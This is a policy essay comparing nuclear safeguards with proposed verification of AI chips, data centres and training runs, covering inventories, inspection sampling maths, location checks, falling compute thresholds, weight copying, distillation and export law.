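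Governments that had already decided to limit their own AI scaling could base an agreement on electricity. Each could cap the total power of its large AI sites, and the others could count those sites by satellite. This would be closer to the American-Soviet missile treaties of the 1970s, which limited launchers that satellites could see, than to the export controls of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The parties would have to lower the caps as chips became more efficient. The agreement would not cover small sites or countries that refused to join.

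Capital could not support even that much. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, racks of processors account for $150 billion of the roughly $240 billion cost of racks and buildings. If new manufacturers halved the price of the racks, the total would fall to about $165 billion. Capital is a barrier largely because chips are expensive, so the barrier would shrink as chip controls failed.

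## How chips and data centres could be counted and inspected

A nuclear-style regime for AI would have to track chips, because neither electricity nor money can replace them as the controlled input. Its safeguards would require a list of declared chips that inspectors can check and a way to find chips missing from that list.

### A declared inventory

An appendix to Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches an early design, meant to show that inspectors could do the job mostly with methods from nuclear arms control. Baker does not offer it as a policy proposal. Each member of a hypothetical treaty would ensure that every advanced AI chip on its territory has a unique identifier. It would report the chip's location and specifications to an international organisation, and do the same for the machines that make chips. Owners could keep data-centre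 chips only in factories, data centres, warehouses and disposal plants, or in transit between them for a limited time. A chip found anywhere else would itself be a violation, as an unauthorised uranium mine would have been under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

Something similar already exists on a small scale. Foreign data centres with special US approval must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026).

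Chips are in one respect easier to count than plutonium, because they are separate objects. The number made minus the number destroyed should equal the number on the list.

But labels and serial numbers can be copied. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the scheme used non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial numbers, to replace servers that had already left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the equipment works, and ideally to have a chip prove its identity while it is switched on. Advanced AI chips can do this by signing a message with a built-in secret key that no other chip has. This test would expose a fake chip, much as a handheld radiation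 detector exposes a dummy uranium container.

Inspections by video would be cheaper, but the owner could replace the live feed with AI-generated video. To make this harder, the inspector would have to give unpredictable instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular rack.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors would not need to see every chip. If *N* is the number of declared chips and *M* the number missing, the number of random checks needed to find at least one gap with probability *p* is

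checks = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

Suppose 10,000 of 1,000,000 declared chips are missing. Each random check then has a 99 percent chance of finding the chip in place. The chance that 230 checks all find the chip in place is 0.99²³⁰, or about 10 percent, so 230 checks have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. About 460 checks would raise this to 99 percent.

The result depends on the share of chips missing. The last two rows below are Baker's own example, in which a serious violation requires 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. He deliberately assumed a stock of 2.5 billion chips, far above production at the time.

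| Declared chips | Missing chips | Checks for a 90% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 230 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2,300 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 23,000 |
| 2,500,000,000 | 100,000 | 58,000 |
| 2,500,000,000 | 10,000 | 580,000 |

Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items and 25,000 seals a year. Even his largest figure is therefore only about three and a half times the agency's current workload.

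The owner must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose, or have time to retrieve a missing one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that officials could name a chip by its serial number and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or consulate. This would disrupt a data centre very little. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia processors, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. At that rate, the owners of a million chips would replace 4,500 faulty ones a year, about 20 times the 230 needed for inspection.

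Owners also lose chips and make clerical errors, so a gap would not prove a violation. If one record in a thousand were wrong for innocent reasons, 230 checks would find at least one such error about a fifth of the time. Inspectors would need the right to follow up on gaps and a rule for how many to tolerate.

### Chips that nobody declared

Random checks cover only the chips a state has declared. If it declares a million chips and hides another 100,000, inspectors could find every declared chip in place and learn nothing about the hidden ones. Similarly, Iraq's declared nuclear fuel was in order while the country built calutrons in other buildings.

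To find undeclared chips, inspectors need an independent count, and the obvious place to make one is the chip factory. Baker proposes instruments on the production machines, checks on the factory's purchases, and permanent monitors at the gates. The United States and the Soviet Union had such monitors at each other's missile plants under a 1987 treaty. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adds a chain of custody from the factory through cutting and packaging to the final owner. The last holder would be responsible for any chips that disappeared on the way. TSMC does most of the packaging for advanced AI chips, which eases Shavit's worry that packaging takes place at more sites than chipmaking does.

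The factory count would cover only new chips. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find them. The number is far higher now, and smugglers have taken many chips to unknown places. An inventory that began in 2027 would therefore miss an unknown number of existing chips. These would matter less as they broke down or became outdated, but until then inspectors could not promise to detect a training run small enough to fit on them.

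The count would also have to include chips made in Chinese factories. If China stayed outside the agreement, inspectors could count the chips made in Taiwan and still not know how many China had.

### Signs of a hidden data centre

Inspectors could also look for sites that use undeclared chips. The table compares this search with the search for a secret centrifuge plant. The electricity figures assume a centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one significant quantity a year, and 10,000 H100-equivalents as efficient as those at Colossus 2.

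| Clue | Centrifuge plant | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 30 to 95 kilowatts | About 8,500 kilowatts |
| Heat | Comparable to a restaurant | Much greater, and steady day and night |
| Construction | Fits an ordinary industrial building | Large cooling equipment and a strong power supply |
| Traces after removal | Uranium particles | None from the chips |
| What the clue proves | Enriched uranium is hard to explain away | The site may be an ordinary data centre |

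A data centre is far easier to spot while it is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates both ordinary and infrared satellite detection as feasible within a year, and notes that governments already have methods for detecting underground construction. But satellite detection is unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may mistake other industrial buildings for data centres or the reverse.

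Power records have a similar weakness, because climate models and other scientific computing also draw a lot of electricity for long periods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no published estimate of how often a search based on power use would raise a false alarm.

Satellite searches can also miss smaller sites. A site just under 100 megawatts, which Epoch AI would have difficulty finding, could run almost 118,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's efficiency, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in less than a month. The same site would need about 20 months to complete a run that took all of New Carlisle 90 days. National intelligence agencies have better images than Epoch AI and can intercept messages or recruit informants, so they would probably find more. Even so, a satellite search is a much better check on the very largest runs than on every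 run above the thresholds now in use.

Chips leave behind nothing like the uranium particles that the IAEA found at Turquzabad. If they were removed before inspectors arrived, an empty hall with a large power supply would show only that something had been there. Inspectors would therefore need the right to enter a suspect site quickly. Baker's design includes such "challenge inspections", which would matter more for AI than complementary access does for uranium.

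### Checking where a chip is

A server in a known place can help establish where a chip is. It sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, could not answer in less than 17 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, since the owner may have delayed it on purpose.

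Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chips' software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. They also note that a fast private fibre line could make a chip seem closer than it is if inspectors assumed ordinary internet speeds, and that someone who took over a server could fake the timings. The method can't track a chip in a crate or a warehouse, when smugglers are most likely to divert it. A chip that never responds is suspicious, but it may be broken or switched off.

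Developers have already built rudimentary location-reporting software for the H100. Nvidia is developing its own version as part of an optional software package, which will be available first on its newer Blackwell chips. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that such software only reports where a chip is and leaves it to an exporter or a regulator to act. The paper proposes adding a security chip that would build enforcement into the hardware. This would be more powerful, but it would be much harder to persuade foreign buyers to accept it.

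In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require some kind of location check on exported AI chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment. The working prototype makes Foster's account plausible.

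In July, lawmakers moved to put three chip-control measures into the annual defence bill (Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval needed to attach them. The final text was still pending on 4 December, so the location check was not yet law.

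The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism and would let it choose the kind, such as timed signals or "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, since inspectors in Iraq in 1991 met trucks carrying away the equipment they had come to see.

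The bill would cover only chips sent abroad, and most of the largest data centres are in the United States. It could make smuggling harder, but a US-China agreement would also have to count chips in the United States.

### Checking what the chips compute

Even a perfect inventory of chips would not show whether a data centre was training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. Shavit proposes a way to check this without making developers reveal their secrets.

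During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. Under Shavit's scheme, the chip's built-in software would pause it at random moments, about once every ten days in the worked example, and copy those weights. It would also save a hash, a short code that identifies the copy. The developer would store the copies, along with a "training transcript" that records the data in order, the settings, and the full set of weights at intervals.

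Inspectors would then choose chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to produce a transcript that explains it. Repeating a whole training run would take as much computing as the original, so the inspectors would repeat only a few short stretches and see whether the weights came out nearly the same. They would do this on an isolated set of computers that both sides trusted. They could use the same computers to check whether the run had broken a rule, for example by using too much training compute or forbidden data.

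Shavit's method relies on training being nearly repeatable, rather than on a material balance. Training on the same data in the same order, with the same settings, gives almost the same weights.

Shavit estimates how many chips inspectors would have to check in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90 percent chance of catching any run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end, they would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000, this would take 232 people, somewhat fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips, so on the same assumptions, enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ operations would take only about 23,000 checks a year. Using fewer chips for longer would barely help a cheat, because inspectors would have more chances to sample each chip.

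These numbers assume that nobody can forge a transcript, and Shavit presents preventing forgery as an open problem. The scheme builds on an earlier method that researchers have already fooled. A government that wanted to hide a forbidden model might even use more computing power to forge the transcript than to train the model. Forgery would be harder if developers committed to their training data in advance, but it is not obvious how to do this for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own data during training. Frontier developers now use reinforcement learning heavily.

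The chip's software also cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. Until it can, some chips would have to be exempt, so inspectors could vouch only for the rest.

### Which methods are ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) updates these ideas for rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that developers described their declared work accurately, that this work obeyed the rules, that no secret work took place in declared data centres, and that there were no secret data centres. A cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks. The paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

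| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own activity | The chip's supplier may be untrustworthy, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Sensors show how much computing took place, and the declared work must add up to it | Inspectors also need trusted computers of their own |
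| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on the developer | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Governments could use the last three layers fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The six layers are also not fully independent. Network taps and power sensors monitor only the chips they are attached to, so finding a hidden data centre would depend mostly on informants and intelligence agencies, as finding hidden enrichment plants has.

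Ansari rates 20 hardware-related measures, using published research rather than new tests. Physical inspection, coarse monitoring of power use and cloud companies' records are ready now. Chip registries and checks that locate chips by timing signals need engineering but no new science. Counters that reliably measure how much computing a chip does, proofs of training such as Shavit's, and remote off-switches still need research, and a treaty between rivals would need these measures most.

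Part of the technology exists. The H100 has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. The chip also has a protected mode that can prove to an outsider which program ran. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this kind of technology with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, to run safety tests on a model without exposing it. But Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the protected mode did not yet work across many chips at once, and a frontier training run uses tens of thousands or more.

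Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop full on-chip controls, and that the new chips would need another 4 years to become common enough. If the companies started in early 2027, the controls would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and 2035. By then China may make enough of its own chips to ignore the controls.

Ansari does not expect any chip to withstand tampering by a determined government, and thinks the standard should be the IAEA's, which is that tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find. A well-equipped laboratory can alter a single chip, but altering thousands one by one is impractical. A backdoor added during design or manufacture is a greater danger, because every chip would then have it. China and the United States would each have reason to fear backdoors in the other's chips.

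### Are the difficulties no worse than nuclear ones?

Baker concluded in 2023 that, with certain preparations, most of the foreseeable difficulties in verifying an AI treaty through hardware would be manageable by the standard of nuclear arms control. He counts a difficulty as manageable if states adopted a nuclear arms control system that worked despite a difficulty at least as great.

Baker draws good examples from nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so states might also disclose their data centres. Under a later treaty, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. Baker estimates that interruptions to data centres would cost about 0.006 percent of world output, compared with 0.002 percent for nuclear inspections. He treats anything less than ten times the nuclear cost as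 roughly similar, which is generous, but neither cost is prohibitive.

The argument is weaker on secrecy. A soft cover works because an inspector only has to count what is under it, whereas an AI inspector has to learn something about the computation. Baker recognises this. His conclusion that verification would be manageable depends on preparation, mainly the development of secure inspection methods that protect privacy, which is the hardest technical problem in verification. His paper with colleagues two years later still lists the necessary technology as unfinished, as does Ansari.

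Baker also compares individual difficulties with those of nuclear agreements. The Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections from one rival, at a limited number of military sites. The IAEA inspects commercial plants in many countries, but it measures a material whose physics nobody disputes. A treaty on AI might need inspections as intrusive as those the Soviet Union accepted and as broad as the IAEA's, for a technology that changes every year, which is a combination no nuclear agreement has had to handle.

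The conclusion also assumes that dangerous models will continue to need thousands of specialised chips, that ordinary consumer chips cannot be used to get around the rules, and that the states with most of the chips take part and keep letting inspectors in. Baker writes that the strongest nuclear systems have had no known major failures. For the IAEA, that claim covers only its system in states with an Additional Protocol, and Iran had stopped applying its protocol in 2021. The record shows that inspectors do well when they have wide access and help from intelligence agencies, but it gives little reassurance about a government that shuts them out.

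Baker's other preparation is to start with a limited system that can grow, and the history of nuclear safeguards supports this well. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors, because governments would not accept more until they had some experience of inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that checks on exported chips could serve as a similar trial for later agreements. These checks would give inspectors practice with serial numbers, random requests and timed signals, and the Super Micro case shows how much they need it. But the IAEA took more than 30 years to get from research reactors to the Additional Protocol, and governments took that last step because of Iraq's secret programme.

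## What has no nuclear counterpart: falling requirements and copyable models

Inspectors who count chips also have to know how many are enough to be a concern. The IAEA has used the same 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium for decades, but the number of chips needed to train an equally capable model falls every year as developers find ways to do it with less computing. Anyone who has a trained model can copy it, and no physical property separates the models a government might forbid from those it wants to encourage.

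### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a given capability requires. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast it improves. Single tests of AI models become too easy within a few years, so the researchers combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty on the same scale, so that a model scores about 50 percent on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. They then related capability to training compute *F*:

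*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra computing helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). The researchers estimated *k* at 0.168 from three generations of Llama models. Within each generation, the models differ in size but share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which cuts the computing needed by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

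At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations takes 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and about 3 × 10²⁴ after two years. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an older estimate of threefold a year. An estimate based on the Llama 3.1 models alone is twentyfold, but Ho and colleagues distrust it. The table shows how many H100s a developer would need for a 90-day run at 40 percent utilisation, starting from the 32,000 that 10²⁶ operations require.

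| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations after two years | H100s after two years | H100s after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 400 |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 | 25 |
| Twentyfold | 2.5 × 10²³ | 80 | Less than one |

The last entry is absurd, which is a good reason not to extrapolate the highest estimate very far. But even the lowest of these rates would make nuclear safeguards unworkable. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell threefold a year, the amount would drop from 8 kilograms to about 900 grams in two years and about 100 grams in four.

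Running a finished model gets cheaper too. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

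### Frontier models below the threshold

Two American state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set their threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations than this. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, adds that Kaplan thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶, even with no limit on its research.

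Outsiders had mostly guessed too high, so a regulator who relied on their estimates would have thought the threshold was working. The disclosure alarmed some people who favour agreements based on monitoring computing power. One proposal is to publish new training methods, on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out that this is safe only until an unwatched cluster is large enough to use the methods, and suspects that this will happen soon.

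In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more computing. He guesses that Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, may have needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If methods have since become three times as efficient, an equally capable model would still need 10²⁶. These are one analyst's guesses, and he had previously overestimated the computing behind another Claude model. Still, they show that the threshold may have failed for many capable models but not yet for the most dangerous ones.

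Efficiency may also be improving faster than the historical average. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied research at Anthropic with access to internal information. Its main estimate, reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges.

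### Why a lead can last

The usual reply is that better algorithms help everyone, including whoever has the most chips. Suppose a leader has *R* times as much computing as a follower, both know the same methods, and efficiency improves *g*-fold a year. If the follower gets no more chips, it reaches the leader's present capability after

delay in years = ln *R* / ln *g*

If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a tenfold shortage of computing power delays the follower by 1.3 years, a hundredfold shortage by 2.6 years, and a thousandfold shortage by 3.9 years. The new American rule on foreign data centres starts to apply at 760 H100s, and New Carlisle has roughly a thousand times that much computing power.

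The delay could be longer, because some methods work well only in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves a tenth of the computing in a run of 10²⁰ operations but three quarters in a run of 10²⁵. A small developer would gain little from such a technique even if it knew all the details. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test how common such techniques are.

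Chip controls can keep one country ahead of another for as long as they restrict the second country's chips, but they can only delay when the second country reaches a given dangerous capability. If that capability is helping someone make a pandemic virus, the leading country's better model is of limited comfort, although the leader may have used the delay to prepare defences.

### Moving the threshold

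Regulators can lower a threshold as efficiency improves. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The company expects this to affect it more than most competitors because it believes it trains more efficiently. But with efficiency improving sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress, and a legislature may take longer than that to agree on the next cut.

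Each cut to the compute line also brings in more developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that a line at 10²⁵ operations would impose costs on small companies and help rich ones. He put leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed line, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later implies that many frontier models are much closer to 10²⁵ than Sacks thought, but his worry about small companies still stands. If efficiency keeps improving, a line low enough to cover a dangerous capability will eventually cover university laboratories.

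Limits could also use measures other than training compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested basing them partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Kaplan objects that this leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning. According to figures in 机器之心, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but was less capable, scoring 137 against 149 on Anthropic's index. A limit set between the two losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

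Developers could also make the loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for a low loss. A general capability score is harder to fake without making the product worse, but nobody can measure it until the model exists, whereas an official can refuse a chip licence before then. Kaplan would combine several measures and have outside evaluators work inside the companies.

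Governments could also limit a company's research computing as a whole. Finding a better algorithm takes many experiments, and experiments take chips. In a model that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses, progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

With the same labour, a tenfold cut in research computing would reduce progress to about 35 percent of its former rate. The exponents are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, chips remain a useful point of control when no single run is large. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their computing between customers, safety work and research on new capabilities, and that an independent auditor check the figures. By its rough estimate, a 15 percent cap on capabilities research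 from January 2027 would delay runaway AI-driven progress by a year. Inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing, and determining this is the least developed part of verification.

### Copying the weights

Nuclear material accounting works because plutonium that is stolen or given away leaves a shortfall. A thief who copies a developer's model weights leaves the original file unchanged, so both of them have the model. The developer may find a trace of the theft in its network logs, but an inspector can't detect it by counting what remains.

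Moving a nuclear programme across a border means moving reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists, and other governments have a fair chance of noticing. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) contrast this with an AI model, which very little can stop from spreading once its developer has published the weights. Users can also remove the model's safeguards by briefly training it further on harmful data. Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments can use chips to limit who builds the most advanced models, but have almost no hope of containing the models afterwards.

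That is right about published weights but too pessimistic about unpublished ones, which a developer can guard, though perhaps not well enough. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to work on the security of its weights.

In October 2026, the best downloadable model for hacking and computer security was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It performed as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The lag may be different for other skills. If the computing needed to train a given model keeps falling sixfold a year, a group with a thousandth of the leader's computing would need almost four years to train an equal model, but it could download one in about seven months if the lag holds.

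Defenders of chip controls reply that a model is useless without chips to run it. The need for chips limits a government that wants a million copies doing research or reading its citizens' messages, but it restrains a small group much less. At o3's price in early 2025, a million questions cost about $300,000. Eighteen months later, a million answers of the same quality cost about $400.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that falling prices are a reason to worry less about open models, because the newest closed models are also becoming cheaper at any given level of performance. Lower prices may well keep ordinary customers with the leading companies. But a criminal who wants a model without safeguards, or a government that fears an American company could cut it off, has reasons besides price to prefer their own copy.

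### Distillation

A competitor can acquire part of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer still needs chips, but the stronger model's owner has already done the most expensive part of the work. The nearest nuclear precedent is Khan's theft of centrifuge designs, after which Pakistan still had to build the machines and enrich the uranium.

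On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report of November 2026. Their defence has some merit because distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

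Nobody has published a good measurement of how much it helped. One American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer. If the American official is right, American companies' sales of access have undermined export controls on chips.

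Distillation also makes training compute a misleading measure. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the compute used in the final training run does not reflect everything that went into them. A regulator that uses a compute threshold has the same problem, since a distilled model could be dangerous and still fall well below it.

Unlike a thief, a company that distils a stronger model needs continuing access to it, so the owner can look for suspicious accounts and close them. The company also tends to follow the leader rather than overtake it, so chip controls could still affect who reaches a new capability first, even if distillation let others follow soon after.

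### What export law can reach

Governments already restrict exports of software and technical knowledge, and these rules could in principle cover models. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has examined how far they do so in practice. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to CoCom, governments control software if it is on a list or "specially designed or modified" for a listed item, and technical information if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance level that makes it subject to control. Trained models, training data and algorithms could all qualify as such information, but general-purpose ones are rarely "required" in this sense. The table applies these rules to five simplified cases.

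| What the exporter sends | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A basic learning algorithm | No licence, because it has too many uses to be "required" for any one item |
| Weights already published online | No licence, because information in the public domain is generally exempt |
| Unpublished weights of a general model | Probably no licence, unless a government lists them or a catch-all control applies |
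| A model trained specifically to guide a listed missile | Probably a licence |
| An unpublished model meant for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | A licence, under catch-all controls |

The exemption for public information is the largest gap. A company might need a licence to send dangerous weights privately to one foreign customer, but not to post them for the whole world. Nuclear export rules also exempt public information, but someone with a published bomb design still needs fissile material to build the bomb, whereas published weights are the finished product.

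A government could close part of the gap by listing weights above some level of capability. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have covered some unpublished weights. Such rules are hard to enforce, and SIPRI notes that officials would need special audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Some researchers may not realise that they are exporters. Licensing every transfer of a widely useful model would also seriously disrupt ordinary trade and research.

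### Where to draw the line

SIPRI finds that governments have clear rules for exports connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but have not agreed which other military and security uses of AI are too dangerous to allow. Klyman and Piliero see this as a basic difference between AI and nuclear technology. A country can run a power reactor on imported fuel without enriching to weapons grade or reprocessing, and the United States has agreements along these lines with nearly 50 countries. But an AI model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and it has no separate dangerous mode that inspectors could forbid.

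The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich thinks this contrast oversimplifies the nuclear case. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich writes that most proliferation crises centered on disagreements about where the line between harmful and beneficial uses lay. In Röhrlich's account, these thresholds came from political, legal and technical negotiation, and governments adopted the instruments they could agree on, even when others would have been harder to evade.

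Governments can set up controls without a perfect boundary between peaceful and military uses, as they did for nuclear technology. India called its 1974 test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Japan built Rokkasho to reprocess fuel for civilian reactors, although Klyman and Piliero say reprocessing has no peaceful purpose. Specialists still disagree about whether fuel enriched to just below 20 percent could be used in a bomb.

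But nuclear negotiators could measure what they were arguing about. A laboratory could determine whether a sample was above or below any percentage they chose, and the percentage had a known relation to the difficulty of making a bomb. AI negotiators can measure training compute, but its relation to danger is loose and changing. They can also try to define danger directly, but nobody can yet measure it well.

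A leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress took the second course. It would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Even with agreed thresholds, an official would have to predict deaths from a model that few people had used.

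Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, instead try to classify what AI companies do with their computers. They accept that the boundary is fuzzy and prefer to restrict some harmless work rather than let harmful work through. They concede that the simplest robust rule would restrict everything an AI company does. The Acheson-Lilienthal report took the same approach to uranium mining, but applying it to AI would sacrifice more. AI Frontiers notes that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas companies in almost every industry can use AI.

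### Value by degrees

AI Frontiers contrasts the bomb, which transforms a country's position at once, with AI, whose value grows with its performance. This again slightly overstates how abrupt the nuclear change is. Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium changed how other governments treated the country before it had any weapon, and a few untested bombs are worth less than an arsenal on reliable missiles. But the first bomb is still an unusually large step, and no AI model released so far has had a comparable effect on a country's standing. Gradual value also helps regulators, because chip controls can be worthwhile even if smugglers get some chips through.

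The argument also assumes that danger rises as smoothly as usefulness. A model might be only slightly better than its predecessor on most tests but be the first that can carry out a major cyberattack unaided. AI Frontiers allows for one large step, a superintelligence that gives its creator a lasting advantage, but calls the concept ambiguous and unproven. METR's findings make this exception harder to set aside. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself, while Tadepalli puts the share below half. Either figure means that a lead in AI already helps a company extend it. If that effect grew strong enough, being a few months ahead could matter as much as having the first nuclear bomb.

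### Which differences would defeat a chip regime

The lack of an agreed line makes chip controls expensive and unpopular, but they can still work because a government can cap the size of training runs without judging their purpose. The gradual gains from more computing power mainly weaken the case for using chip controls against a commercial or military rival.

Falling requirements limit how long the controls can work. For a while, regulators can lower the threshold and inspect smaller clusters. But if requirements fall sixfold a year, a capability that once took 32,000 H100s would take only 25 after four years, or about four servers' worth. Inspectors could not find every group of servers that small in a country, so a chip regime cannot permanently withhold a fixed capability from everyone.

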